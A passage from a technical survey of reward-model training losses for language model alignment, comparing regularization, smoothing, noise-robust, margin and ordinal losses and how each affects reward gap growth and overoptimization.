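This gives a gap of 1.6 for c = 0.1, 3.4 for c = 0.01 and 5.2 for c = 0.001. A much weaker penalty therefore widens the gap only moderately.

Weight decay has little effect in a short run, though. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained on 51,200 pairs in batches of 128, which is 400 steps per epoch, with learning rates of at most 0.000005. In its usual form, weight decay multiplies the weights at each step by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and a coefficient. Even with a coefficient of 0.1, 400 steps would shrink the weights by at most 0.02% in total. In runs like this, early stopping must provide nearly all the regularization.

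### Iterative data smoothing

Stopping early also leaves the well-supported gaps short of their targets. Zhu and colleagues' alternative keeps training but changes the labels as it goes:

1. Give each comparison a label of 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost.
2. Train the reward model for one epoch on the log loss with the current labels, using step size α.
3. Replace each label with (1 − γ) times its old value plus γ times the reward model's predicted probability that the first response wins.
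4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rewards settle.

The reward gap quickly approaches the log-odds for a pair with many comparisons, before the labels have changed much. If a pair has few comparisons, its labels move towards the model's initial prediction of one half before the gap grows much.

Zhu and colleagues prove that in a simplified version, the gap eventually returns to zero if annotators disagree at all. But the simplification uses one shared label for both sides of the disagreement, which moves the minority's labels the wrong way. Following the algorithm label by label, with small steps and a pair whose gap is its own parameter, gives a different endpoint. If a fraction p of annotators prefer the first response, the gap settles where

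z = R · (p − σ(z)).

R is proportional to α/γ and to the number of labels on the pair. In the table, R equals the number of labels. The resulting gap minimizes the log loss plus a penalty of z²/(2R), so data smoothing works like weight decay that weakens as the pair gets more labels.

| Labels on the pair | Gap if unanimous | Gap at 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | – |
| 10 | 1.63 | 1.24 |
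| 100 | 3.36 | 1.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.25 | 2.17 |

A single label now has little effect, while 1,000 labels at 90% agreement bring the gap close to its proper value of 2.20.

Zhu and colleagues first tested data smoothing on versions of the hard example with 10 and 20 responses, using only 60 comparisons and a single random seed. Under the ordinary log loss, the loss on new comparisons rose as training continued, and the policy overoptimized. The same happened with an older method that subtracts an uncertainty margin from each reward, whose guarantees require bounded rewards. With data smoothing, the loss kept falling and the policy reached the best response.

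In a test with language models, a 6-billion-parameter gold model labeled pairs from a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue by sampling from its Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the labels included realistic disagreement. Reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters began to overfit after one or two epochs when trained on the log loss, but their test loss kept falling with data smoothing. A policy trained on rewards from the log-loss model began to lose gold reward within a few thousand steps, while a policy trained on rewards from the smoothed version kept gaining it.

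Both methods used the version of the reward model with the lowest evaluation loss. So the comparison was already with an early-stopped reward model, and early stopping alone did not prevent overoptimization. The language-model runs set γ to 0.7, so only 9% of the original label remains after two updates. At that setting, the method depends heavily on the reward model being mostly right after its first epoch, and would reinforce any systematic error learned by then.

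### Where the growth happens inside the network

A reward model's last layer multiplies a hidden state h, the list of numbers that the network computes for a prompt and response, by a weight vector W. The reward is therefore

r = ‖W‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ,

where ‖·‖ is a vector's length, or norm, and ψ is the angle between W and h. The gap has the same form, with the difference h_chosen − h_rejected in place of h. Hong, Lee and colleagues found that ‖W‖ stays close to its initial value of 1. To widen a gap, training must therefore move the two hidden states further apart or turn their difference towards W. In two 3-billion-parameter models, the average distance between chosen and rejected hidden states grew steadily over the epoch, and so did its spread.

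They attribute overoptimization mainly to the spread of the norms ‖h‖ across responses, but their own measurements make it unlikely that this spread directly causes large rewards. The plotted norms run only from 174 to 186 for one model and from 90.75 to 92.75 for the other, and if the angle stays the same, a 2% longer hidden state changes the reward by only 2%. The reward is far more sensitive to the angle. With a norm of 180, a reward of 3 corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees, and turning the hidden state by one more degree brings the reward to about zero. The spread of norms may still be a useful sign that the network treats unfamiliar text differently.

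Their remedy adds a penalty called batch sum-to-zero regularization (BSR) to the log loss:

λ · (average reward of all responses in the batch)².

To test it, they trained reward models on pairs labeled by a gold model, ArmoRM, and evaluated them in four settings. The prompts were either the training prompts or new ones, and the responses came from either the 17 language models that wrote the training responses or four new ones. They measured accuracy on pairs when both the prompts and the language models were the ones used in training, and Kendall's τ over four responses in the other three settings. Kendall's τ is 1 if the reward model's ranking matches the gold model's and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. These are the results for Qwen2.5 3B.

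| Training loss | Both familiar (accuracy) | New prompts (τ) | New models (τ) | Both new (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 85.0% | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.587 |
| Log loss with BSR | 85.4% | 0.720 | 0.599 | 0.611 |
| Hinge loss | 84.9% | 0.698 | 0.578 | 0.569 |
| Log loss with extra push on each reward | 84.5% | 0.686 | 0.560 | 0.556 |

BSR also had the highest τ in every test on three other base models, though on Qwen2.5 1.5B the gain was only 0.0007 when both prompts and responses were new. The last row adds terms that push chosen rewards above zero and rejected rewards below it, and it did worse than the log loss in every test, as Hong, Lee and colleagues had predicted. The hinge loss results fit their account less well. The hinge loss removes the incentive to widen a gap beyond its target, so it should have helped consistently if wide gaps were the main problem, but it beat the log loss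 in some tests and did worse in others.

Hong, Lee and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter model without a gold model, using RM-Bench, a benchmark that groups pairs by difficulty. Raising λ from 0 to 0.01 increased accuracy on the hard pairs, which differ subtly, from 47.8% to 55.7%, but reduced accuracy on the easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%. The overall score hardly changed (70.1% against 70.0%). That may be a good trade, since they cite a finding that hard-pair accuracy is the best predictor of the resulting policy's quality and that easy-pair accuracy hardly predicts it.

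They then trained 1.5-billion-parameter policies. With a 3-billion-parameter reward model, the gold reward leveled off in the second half of training under the log loss but kept rising with BSR. For policies trained with the 8-billion-parameter reward models, they measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 as a judge and corrects for response length.

| Policy | Average length | Win rate |
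|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Trained on log loss rewards | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| Trained on BSR rewards | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The difference in win rate is about five of the benchmark's 805 prompts, so the much shorter answers are the clearer result. Another team published the log loss model, so its training may have differed in other ways.

### Rewards of +100 and −100

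BSR penalizes the square of a batch's average reward, so it can miss the extreme rewards it is meant to penalize. Rewards of +100 and −100 average to zero and incur no penalty, while rewards of 1.5 and 0.5 average to 1 and do incur one, although they differ by only 1. The gradient of the penalty as defined is proportional to the batch average, so it pushes every reward in the batch equally and doesn't change the gaps between them. The paper instead gives a gradient proportional to each response's own reward, which would restrain outliers. That gradient belongs to a different penalty, the average of the squared rewards, which would be 10,000 for rewards of +100 and −100.

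So BSR mostly sets the zero point, which the log loss does not determine. The training plots for the 3-billion-parameter reward models fit this reading. The average reward rises from about 1 to 3 under the log loss and from about −0.75 to 1 with BSR, which is a similar rise from a lower start.

It is less obvious why fixing the zero point should improve rankings. One possible reason is that the hidden states of all responses share a large common part. Holding the average reward near zero makes W nearly perpendicular to that part, so the rewards shift less when it changes on unfamiliar text. Hong, Lee and colleagues did not compare BSR with a penalty on squared rewards. That comparison could show whether the size of the rewards matters separately.

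### Updates that depend on distance

The distance between hidden states also affects how fast each pair trains. *When Distance Distracts* extends the earlier point about the last layer to the whole network and shows, under a smoothness assumption, that

size of the update ≤ k · (1 − σ(z)) · ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖.

The middle factor is the prediction error. k depends on the last layer's weights and on how smoothly the hidden states vary. Among pairs with nearly the same reward gap, the measured updates were larger when the hidden states were further apart.

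This creates a feedback loop if training both separates the hidden states and turns that separation into larger updates. In a toy model of this loop, the gap is the product of a weight and a feature difference, which both start at 1 and are both trained. Under gradient flow, the gap reaches about 7 at time 100 and 12.3 at time 10,000, compared with 4.6 and 9.2 when the gap itself is the only trained parameter. The gap grows faster with the feedback, but its growth is still roughly logarithmic.

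The proposed correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's log loss by the running average distance divided by that pair's distance, so pairs of similar responses count for more. On the benchmark RewardBench, average accuracy rose from 72.3% to 73.6% with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 75.2% to 77.0% with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Most of the gain came from reasoning pairs, which had the smallest distances and where accuracy rose by about 5 points with both models. Accuracy on the difficult chat pairs fell slightly.

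NormBT still pushes the reward gap towards infinity, because multiplying a loss by a positive weight changes how fast the gap grows but not the limit it grows towards.

### A Bayesian loss with a finite optimum

Hong, Tang and Wang change the target itself. Their reward model outputs two numbers for each response, a utility u and a confidence s. For a pair, the difference in utilities gives the predicted probability μ = σ(u_chosen − u_rejected), and the two confidences together give a concentration τ. These define a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for an unknown probability, with mean μ and a spread that narrows as τ grows. The loss is

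−(average of ln q under this distribution) + λ_N · KL(this distribution, uniform distribution),

where q is the unknown probability that the chosen response wins. The first term rewards confidence in the observed label. The second charges for moving away from complete ignorance, and as μ approaches 1 at a fixed τ, its push against a wider gap grows in proportion to 1/(1 − μ). The log loss's push towards a wider gap shrinks in proportion to 1 − μ.

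They prove that the loss on a single pair has one minimum, at finite values of both μ and τ. In terms of the utility gap, it is

u_chosen − u_rejected = ln(1 + 1/λ_N).

With λ_N = 1, the gap is 0.69 and the predicted probability is two thirds, the same as Laplace's rule of succession gives after one success in one trial. With λ_N = 0.1, the gap is 2.40.

The model also reads N example preference pairs in its prompt, which show it the standard to apply, and λ_N is λ/N. At λ = 0.1, the target gap is 4.39 with 8 examples and 6.46 with 64. The target gap stays finite but widens with more examples, even though they concern other prompts and add no labels for this pair.

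An ablation suggests that the KL term helps the model's choices match the mix of preferences in the examples. The team varied this mix and measured how far the model's choices were from it. With 32 examples, the average error was 0.10 for the Bayesian loss with its KL term, 0.25 without the term, and 0.26 for a log loss model that also read the examples.

For reinforcement learning, the reward for a response is its utility multiplied by a positive function of its confidence. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained this way solved 53.8% of the problems in MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 51.4% using a log loss reward model and 50.4% using a program that checked the answers. The difference between the two reward models is 12 problems, and they also differed in size and in whether they saw examples. With λ = 0.5, which sets a smaller target gap, the score was 50.2%. Proxy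 and true reward weren't tracked over long training in any of these runs, so the results don't show whether the finite optimum delays overoptimization.

The combined reward also loses part of the guarantee, because the theorem limits only the utility gap on labeled pairs and not the utility or confidence of a new response. Adding an arbitrary constant to every utility leaves the loss unchanged, but multiplying utility by confidence turns that constant into a bonus that differs between responses, which can change the response the policy prefers.

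## Mislabeled pairs and losses with a limited penalty

In the worst case discussed so far, a single label happened to come from an annotator who accurately reported a minority opinion. Labels can also be wrong, and *RE-PO* lists annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, uneven expertise and careless or hostile feedback among the causes. A loss with a limited penalty for misordered pairs can stop wrong labels from distorting the fit, but it doesn't necessarily limit the rewards.

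### What a wrong label does to the log loss

Suppose a label is wrong and the reward model correctly scores the "rejected" response far higher. The log loss on that pair is then roughly the size of the gap between the two scores, and its slope is close to −1, the steepest it can be. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace et al., 2024) points out that DPO therefore makes its strongest updates on the pairs where the policy most contradicts the label, which are likely to include the mislabeled ones.

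Under the log loss, a single wrong label can shrink the reward gaps on every other pair. Suppose each gap is a weight w times a feature difference, and the data contains 99 correctly labeled pairs and one mislabeled pair. If every pair has a difference of 1, the loss is lowest at w = 4.6. If the mislabeled pair instead has a difference of 10, because one response is much better, the best w falls to 2.2, which roughly halves the gaps on the correct pairs. Under the sigmoid loss, the same label has little effect. At w = 1, its gradient is already about 40,000 times smaller than the combined gradient of the correct pairs.

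In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) measure the effect of mislabeled pairs by how far a small share of flipped labels moves the trained parameters. As the model becomes more confident that a label is wrong, the label's influence levels off above zero under the log loss and grows without limit under IPO's squared loss. They call a loss redescending if the influence falls to zero.

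### How noisy preference labels are

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that put preference noise at 20% to 40% for both human and AI annotators. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 5% to 20% as a rule of thumb. Fujisawa and colleagues estimated about 25% noise in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, using only a model trained on the noisy labels. That estimate is rough, because the same method at the same setting returned 24% on movie reviews with 40% of labels flipped, although it was nearly perfect on another dataset.

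Removing the suspect pairs from Anthropic's dataset improved the results of every training method tested. But the removed pairs included many in which an assistant should refuse the prompt and both responses gave the information anyway. Neither label is clearly wrong for such a pair.

These figures mix errors with disagreement. If 70% of people prefer one response, 30% of individual labels will contradict the majority even when every annotator reports their preference accurately. The Bradley–Terry model already allows for this disagreement, so a noise estimate of 30% does not mean that annotators misreported 30% of their preferences.

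### Losses that random flips leave unchanged

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a known result from classification to reward models. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals the same constant K for every gap z. The sigmoid and ramp losses are both symmetric with K = 1. The ramp loss falls in a straight line from 1 at z = −1 to 0 at z = 1 and is flat outside that range. The unhinged loss, 1 − z, is symmetric with K = 2.

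Suppose annotators flip each label with the same probability ε, which is below one half. If z is the gap according to the correct label, the expected loss is

(1 − ε) · ℓ(z) + ε · ℓ(−z)
= (1 − ε) · ℓ(z) + ε · (K − ℓ(z))
= (1 − 2ε) · ℓ(z) + εK.

The noisy loss is therefore the clean loss times a positive constant, plus another constant. The same reward model minimizes both, for any network and any preferences.

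Nishimori and colleagues also allow the flip rate to depend on whether the first-listed or second-listed response truly won. They replace the two rates with a weighted average, which is valid if the listing order is random but not in general. Suppose a dataset always lists GPT-4's response first and 40% of people prefer it. Annotators correctly report every preference for GPT-4's response but flip 40% of the preferences for the other one. The recorded support for GPT-4's response is then 40% + 0.4 · 60% = 64%, so a reward model trained with either a symmetric loss or the log loss ranks it higher. The theorem therefore doesn't cover favoritism towards one model, which is the paper's own motivating example of unequal flip rates.

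Another theorem assumes unlimited data on every pair and majority preferences that agree with the true reward. Under these assumptions, a reward model trained with a symmetric loss ranks all responses correctly despite flipped labels. Optimizing the learned reward under a KL penalty then gives a higher average true reward than the reference model's, because the weights e^(r/β) rise with true quality. But the theorem doesn't address overoptimization, since its assumptions rule out the ranking errors among top responses that cause it.

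### Handwritten digits and chat responses

In their first experiment, Nishimori and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits. The true reward was the digit's value. They drew the labels using Bradley–Terry probabilities, then flipped some at random. The table gives the percentage of test pairs where the model scored the larger digit higher, averaged over five runs.

| Labels flipped | Log | Hinge | Unhinged | Ramp | Sigmoid |
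|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8 | 89.4 | 77.7 | 92.2 | 91.2 |
| 10% | 80.8 | 81.2 | 76.9 | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| 20% | 73.9 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| 30% | 66.2 | 66.5 | 70.0 | 82.2 | 80.9 |
| 40% | 58.3 | 57.6 | 61.6 | 70.8 | 68.8 |

The theorem isn't the main reason the ramp and sigmoid losses did far better. Liang and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, flipping a fraction ε of the labels changes the log loss's predicted probability from p to p − (2p − 1)ε. With 40% flips, a 90% preference becomes 58%, which still favors the right response. So the log loss's fall to 58.3% must come largely from finite data. The network trained for 100 epochs, long enough to memorize many wrong labels, and the sigmoid and ramp losses push it only weakly to do so.

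The second experiment applied each loss to the policy, as in DPO, and trained Llama-3.2 3B on 20,000 preference pairs for one epoch. GPT-4o-mini compared the resulting answers with reference answers. These are the win rates (%) on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-judged comparisons.

| Loss | No added flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log (DPO) | 60.3 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 55.5 |
| Ramp | 61.2 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 59.5 |
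| Sigmoid | 63.3 | 63.5 | 62.8 | 60.7 |

On Anthropic's dataset, the sigmoid loss beat DPO by 1.3 points with no added label flips and by 2.5 points with 40% added flips. The ramp loss had no real lead over DPO at 40%. The experiments used no separate reward model, so they don't show how far a policy could exploit one trained with a symmetric loss.

### Tolerating noise without moderating rewards

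For any loss, we can write the expected loss under random flips as

(1 − 2ε) · ℓ(z) + ε · [ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z)].

For a symmetric loss, the term in brackets is constant. For the log loss, it is close to |z| when the gap is wide, so it penalizes wide gaps. This term makes the log loss sensitive to flipped labels, but it also keeps the reward model's outputs moderate.

If all the labels on a pair would agree but a fraction ε of them are flipped, the reward gap that minimizes the log loss is the log-odds of the remaining agreement, ln((1 − ε)/ε). This is 2.2 at a flip rate of 10% and 4.6 at 1%. Flips shrink the widest gaps most. At a flip rate of 10%, the gap for a 99.9% preference falls from 6.9 to 2.2, while the gap for a 60% preference falls only from 0.41 to 0.32.

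As we saw earlier, the best gap for the sigmoid loss is infinite for any majority above 50%, so it stays infinite at every flip rate below one half. The ramp loss is flat above 1, so every gap of 1 or more is equally good, and the loss neither widens nor narrows gaps in that range.

Two other methods modify the log loss itself. Label smoothing treats each label as if it had a probability s of being wrong. The noise-corrected log loss, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, introduced for preference data, tries to subtract the effect of flips. Both are easier to understand with the identity ln(1 + e^z) = ln(1 + e^(−z)) + z, which means that ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z for the log loss. Then

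- label smoothing: (1 − s) · ℓ(z) + s · ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + s · z
- noise correction: [(1 − ε) · ℓ(z) − ε · ℓ(−z)]/(1 − 2ε) = ℓ(z) − z · ε/(1 − 2ε).

Label smoothing adds a penalty that rises with the gap z. With smoothing parameter s, the slope of the total loss is zero when 1/(1 + e^z) = s, so the loss is lowest at a finite gap, ln((1 − s)/s), even when a pair has only one label. With s = 0.1, that gap is 2.2, the same as if the pair had many labels and 10% of them were wrong.

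Noise correction instead subtracts a multiple of the gap from the log loss. At ε = 0.1 it subtracts 0.125 per point, so the loss is about −1.25 at a gap of 10 and has no lower bound. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the corrected loss, averaged over random flips, equals the log loss on clean labels, because the amounts subtracted for correct labels and added for wrong ones exactly offset the flips. But this balance requires enough wrong labels. If more than a fraction 1 − ε of a pair's labels agree, the loss on that pair has no lower bound. A pair with only one label always meets this condition.

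The next table uses the earlier model of gradient descent, where the gap is the only parameter and starts at zero. It shows the gap at time 10,000, first for a single label and then for many labels that all agree except for the 10% that are wrong. Smoothing and correction both use a rate of 10%.

| Loss | Largest penalty for a misordered pair | Gap from one label | Gap from many labels, 10% wrong |
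|---|---|---|---|
| Log | none | 9.21 | 2.20 |
| Squared (target 1) | none | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Label smoothing | none | 2.20 | 1.52 |
| Noise-corrected log | none | 1,252 | 9.21 |
| Unhinged | none | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Sigmoid | 1 | 9.21 | 8.98 |
| Ramp | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Savage | 1 | 5.28 | 2.20 |

Label smoothing and the squared loss limit the target gap but not the penalty. The sigmoid loss limits only the penalty. The Savage loss, (1 − σ(z))², also limits the penalty, and its target gap is finite when some labels are wrong, but not when all of them agree. The noise-corrected loss limits neither the gap nor the penalty. None of these losses limits the score of a response unlike any in the training data. That would require a cap on the finished reward. In the digit experiment, Nishimori and colleagues clipped every reward to between −20 and 20.

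Fujisawa and colleagues' own loss, Hölder-DPO, shows the trade-off within one formula. With q = σ(z), the version they train with is

−(1 + γ) · q^γ + γ · q^(1+γ).

At γ = 1, this is the Savage loss minus 1. At γ = 2, the paper's default, ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is always −1, so the loss is symmetric and no longer has a finite target. On movie reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, raising γ from 1 to 2 increased the average true reward from 0.90 to 0.94.

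### Smoothing and correction in practice

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the two modified losses on writing positive movie reviews, with 40% of labels flipped. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and both methods used the actual flip rate.

| Training loss | Separate reward model, then reinforcement learning | Policy trained directly |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
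| Log loss | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Label smoothing | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Noise-corrected log loss | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Label smoothing helped the reward model but hurt the policy trained directly with DPO. This may be because reinforcement learning can make up for smaller reward gaps, while smoothing in DPO directly limits how far the policy moves. Reinforcement learning ran for only one pass over the data, which is too short to show whether the growing reward gaps under the corrected loss lead to overoptimization later.

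Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and compared it with DPO trained on clean labels. At a 30% flip rate, DPO won 34.5% of comparisons, label smoothing 29.9% and noise correction 40.0%. In Nishimori and colleagues' test, by contrast, noise correction was no better than DPO at any flip rate. (Their appendix prints the second term of the corrected loss with the wrong sign, which adds the loss for the reversed label instead of subtracting it. If the code has the same slip, they tested rescaled label smoothing instead.)

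Correction also needs more data. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that the number of pairs needed rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10% and 25 at 40%.

### When the label is right and the reward model is wrong

The sigmoid and ramp losses have little or no gradient when the reward model confidently disagrees with a label, whether the label or the model is wrong. Suppose the model scores a bad response 5 points above a good one, and annotators correctly prefer the good one. In the simple gradient model, the log loss takes 6 units of time to close that gap, and the sigmoid loss takes 158. For a 10-point error, the times are 11 and about 22,000. The ramp loss never closes either gap, because its slope is zero when the bad response leads by more than 1 point.

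Any symmetric loss other than a straight line is nonconvex. If ℓ(z) is convex, so is ℓ(−z). But by symmetry ℓ(−z) equals K − ℓ(z), which is concave, and only a straight line is both convex and concave. Training on a nonconvex loss can stall far from the minimum that the noise theorem describes.

This matters less at the start of training, when the gaps are small and the sigmoid loss still has a useful slope, than when developers retrain a reward model to fix reward hacking. They collect responses that the model overrates, annotators reject them, and the new pairs have large negative gaps. The sigmoid loss is nearly flat at such gaps, so these corrections have as little effect on training as labeling errors with the same gaps.

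Liang and colleagues compromise by mixing the log and sigmoid losses. With the setting that Nishimori and colleagues took from Liang's paper, a pair whose label the model confidently contradicts still gets about a quarter of the maximum weight. The mixed loss also has a finite target for the reward gap, which is 4.8 when the labels would be unanimous but 10% have been flipped. Liang and colleagues' full method also discards the pairs with the highest losses and generates new responses. Its win rate fell by at most 4% when 40% of labels were flipped.

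Luo and colleagues instead estimate a separate reliability weight for each pair. A pair keeps its full weight when the model's prediction matches the label. When the prediction strongly contradicts the label, the pair loses some or all of its weight, or even counts in reverse. Their policy won 53% to 55% of comparisons against DPO trained on clean labels, and its win rate did not decline as the flip rate rose to 30%. But the method flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones.

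They also prove a limit on what any method can learn from one label. Even if we knew the true rewards, and a label was equally likely to be intact or flipped, the best possible guess about which it was would be wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the true gap. This is 12% at a gap of 2 and 0.7% at a gap of 5. Identifying every flip among n pairs takes gaps of about ln n, or 10.6 for 40,000 pairs. In practice the true rewards are unknown, so when a label strongly contradicts the reward model, the error may be the model's. A second label can help show which is wrong. If annotators independently make mistakes 10% of the time, two of them will both be wrong only 1% of the time.

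## Losses that use how much better one response is

A binary preference label records only which response is better, not by how much, even when two annotators agree on it. A reward model trained on the log loss has to infer the size of the gap from other evidence, such as how often annotators disagree about similar pairs. Many datasets, including NVIDIA's HelpSteer collections, also label the strength of the preference, from "slightly better" to "much better", and several losses use these labels directly.

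### Changing the log loss

Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted a margin m from the reward gap before applying the log loss:

ln(1 + e^(−(z − m))).

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for responses that are significantly, moderately, slightly and negligibly better. At a reward gap of 2, the slope of the loss is −0.27 for a slight preference (m = 1) and −0.73 for a strong one (m = 3), compared with −0.12 without a margin. Training therefore pushes the strong pair apart almost three times as hard as the slight one. But the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so it sets no upper limit on the gap. Disagreement among annotators can keep the gap finite, but a margin makes it wider. If 90% of annotators favor the first response and the rest favor the second, all with the same strength, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.20 without a margin,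 3.10 with a margin of 1 and 5.08 with a margin of 3.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the strength outside the logarithm:

m · ln(1 + e^(−z)), with m = 1, 2 or 3.

Under this scaled log loss, a strong preference counts as if the pair appeared three times in the data. At a gap of 2, the slope is −0.12 for a slight preference and −0.36 for a strong one. If all the labels on a pair have the same strength, m multiplies the pair's average loss without changing the best gap, which is still the log-odds and still infinite when annotators are unanimous. Scaling mainly affects which pairs the model fits best when it can't fit them all.

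A third approach turns strength into a probability s, such as 0.75 for a slight preference and 0.95 for a strong one, and minimizes

−s · ln σ(z) − (1 − s) · ln σ(−z).

This is label smoothing with a different rate for each preference level. The loss is lowest when the reward gap is ln(s/(1 − s)), which is 1.10 for the slight preference and 2.94 for the strong one, so the target gap is bounded.

Margins can raise accuracy a little. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 label the strength of preferences in a dialogue dataset. Adding margins based on these labels raised accuracy on the dataset's test pairs from 60.8% to 61.7%. They also propose a margin that needs no strength labels: each pair with a below-average reward gap gets the batch's average gap as its margin. This could make rewards grow much faster.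 If two pairs' gaps can move freely and the margin is treated as fixed within each step, the loss has a slope of at least ½ in size for whichever pair is behind. The two pairs therefore keep overtaking each other, and their average gap grows by at least about a quarter of a point per unit of time. By time 10,000 it would be about 2,500 or more, compared with 9.2 under the ordinary log loss.

### Regression on ratings

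Annotators can also score each response separately. In HelpSteer2 they rated helpfulness and several other qualities from 0 to 4. Rating regression trains the reward r to match the rating by minimizing

(r − rating)².

If the chosen response is rated 3 and the rejected one 2, the target gap is 1. If they are rated 4 and 1, it is 3. When annotators disagree, the target is their average rating, so it stays between 0 and 4.

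A variant keeps the pairs and fits the difference d between the two ratings:

(z − d)².

The target gaps in these examples are again 1 and 3, and no target gap can exceed 4. As with the log loss, the zero point is arbitrary. IPO's loss has the same form but uses one fixed target for every pair.

### Ordinal losses

Afsharrad and colleagues object that people choose margins, weights and soft labels by hand, without a model of how annotators pick a level. Their ordinal loss learns thresholds ζ₁ < ζ₂ < ζ₃ that divide reward gaps into levels:

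- P(slightly better) = σ(ζ₂ − z) − σ(ζ₁ − z)
- P(better) = σ(ζ₃ − z) − σ(ζ₂ − z)
- P(much better) = σ(z − ζ₃).

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the level that the annotator chose. Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. For a slight preference, the loss is lowest when the gap z is 1, the middle of the interval from 0.5 to 1.5. For "much better", the loss is −ln σ(z − 2.5), which is the log loss with a margin of 2.5, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. An open-ended top level is reasonable because "much better" implies a minimum difference but no maximum. However, like Llama 2's margin, it does not limit the widest gaps.

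The next table uses the earlier gradient model, in which the gap is the only parameter. It shows the gap at time 10,000 after a single label, with the thresholds held fixed.

| Loss | Slightly better | Much better | Bounded target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 9.2 | 9.2 | no |
| Log with margin | 10.2 | 12.2 | no |
| Scaled log | 9.2 | 10.3 | no |
| Soft labels | 1.1 | 2.9 | yes |
| Ratings or rating differences | 1 | 3 | yes |
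| Ordinal | 1 | 11.7 | only below the top level |

Learning the thresholds gives rewards and thresholds another way to grow without bound. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every gap already lies in the right interval, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. They therefore add a penalty on the squared thresholds, but this doesn't ensure a finite optimum, as they claim it does, because the penalty doesn't apply to the rewards. A model flexible enough to fit each pair separately would still widen the "much better" gaps forever. In a real model, pairs from the middle levels can limit those gaps through shared features.

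The experiments used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, trained with each loss on two HelpSteer datasets and tested on two benchmarks. The ordinal loss with symmetric thresholds had the highest score in 7 of the 12 comparisons. It averaged 78.5% on RewardBench, compared with 76.8% for the scaled log loss, 75.4% for the margin loss and 73.8% for soft labels.

The ordinal loss also made the reward model's mistakes smaller. On RewardBench pairs that the model ordered wrongly, the average reward gap fell from 3.83 with the ordinary log loss to 0.50 with the ordinal loss, and the largest gap fell from about 20 to below 2.5. Afsharrad and colleagues argue that this matters for reinforcement learning because a large gap in the wrong direction can push the policy toward worse responses. But these are raw gaps, and the threshold penalty shrinks the whole reward scale. Tuning β would cancel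 a change of scale, so a fairer measure would be the gap on wrong pairs relative to the gap on correct ones.

The ordinal model also predicted the annotators' levels better on held-out pairs, which is stronger evidence that the spacing improved. It chose the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time, compared with 16.1% and 48.7% for a model trained on the margin loss, with thresholds fitted to its rewards afterwards.

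### Scores from 1 to 9

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) limits the reward itself. For each response, the model assigns a probability to each digit from 1 to 9, and the reward is the average of the digits weighted by those probabilities. The reward therefore cannot exceed 9, even for a response unlike anything in the training data, whereas none of the losses in the table guarantees an upper limit.

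For a preference pair, the loss is

−ln [sum over i of p_chosen(i) · P(rejected < i)],

where the sum is the chance that a digit drawn for the chosen response is higher than one drawn for the rejected response. If the chosen response gets a 7 or an 8 with equal probability and the rejected one a 6 or a 7, this chance is 75% and the loss is 0.29. If the model is certain of an 8 and a 7, the loss is zero. A gap of 1 can therefore minimize the loss as completely as a gap of 8, so binary labels still don't determine the size of the gap.

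The paper adds quality labels to show how much better one response is than another. Bad responses should score between 1 and 3, normal ones between 4 and 6, and good ones between 7 and 9. A good response should then score 1 to 5 points above a normal one and 4 to 8 points above a bad one. A further adjustment to the loss pushes scores towards the ends of these ranges.

When the team replaced its loss with the log loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks. On role-playing conversations, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with quality labels ordered 75.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 75.3% for the margin loss and 73.8% for the log loss. These tests measure accuracy on fixed responses, so they don't show whether the limit delays overoptimization.

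### Comparisons and ratings from the same annotators

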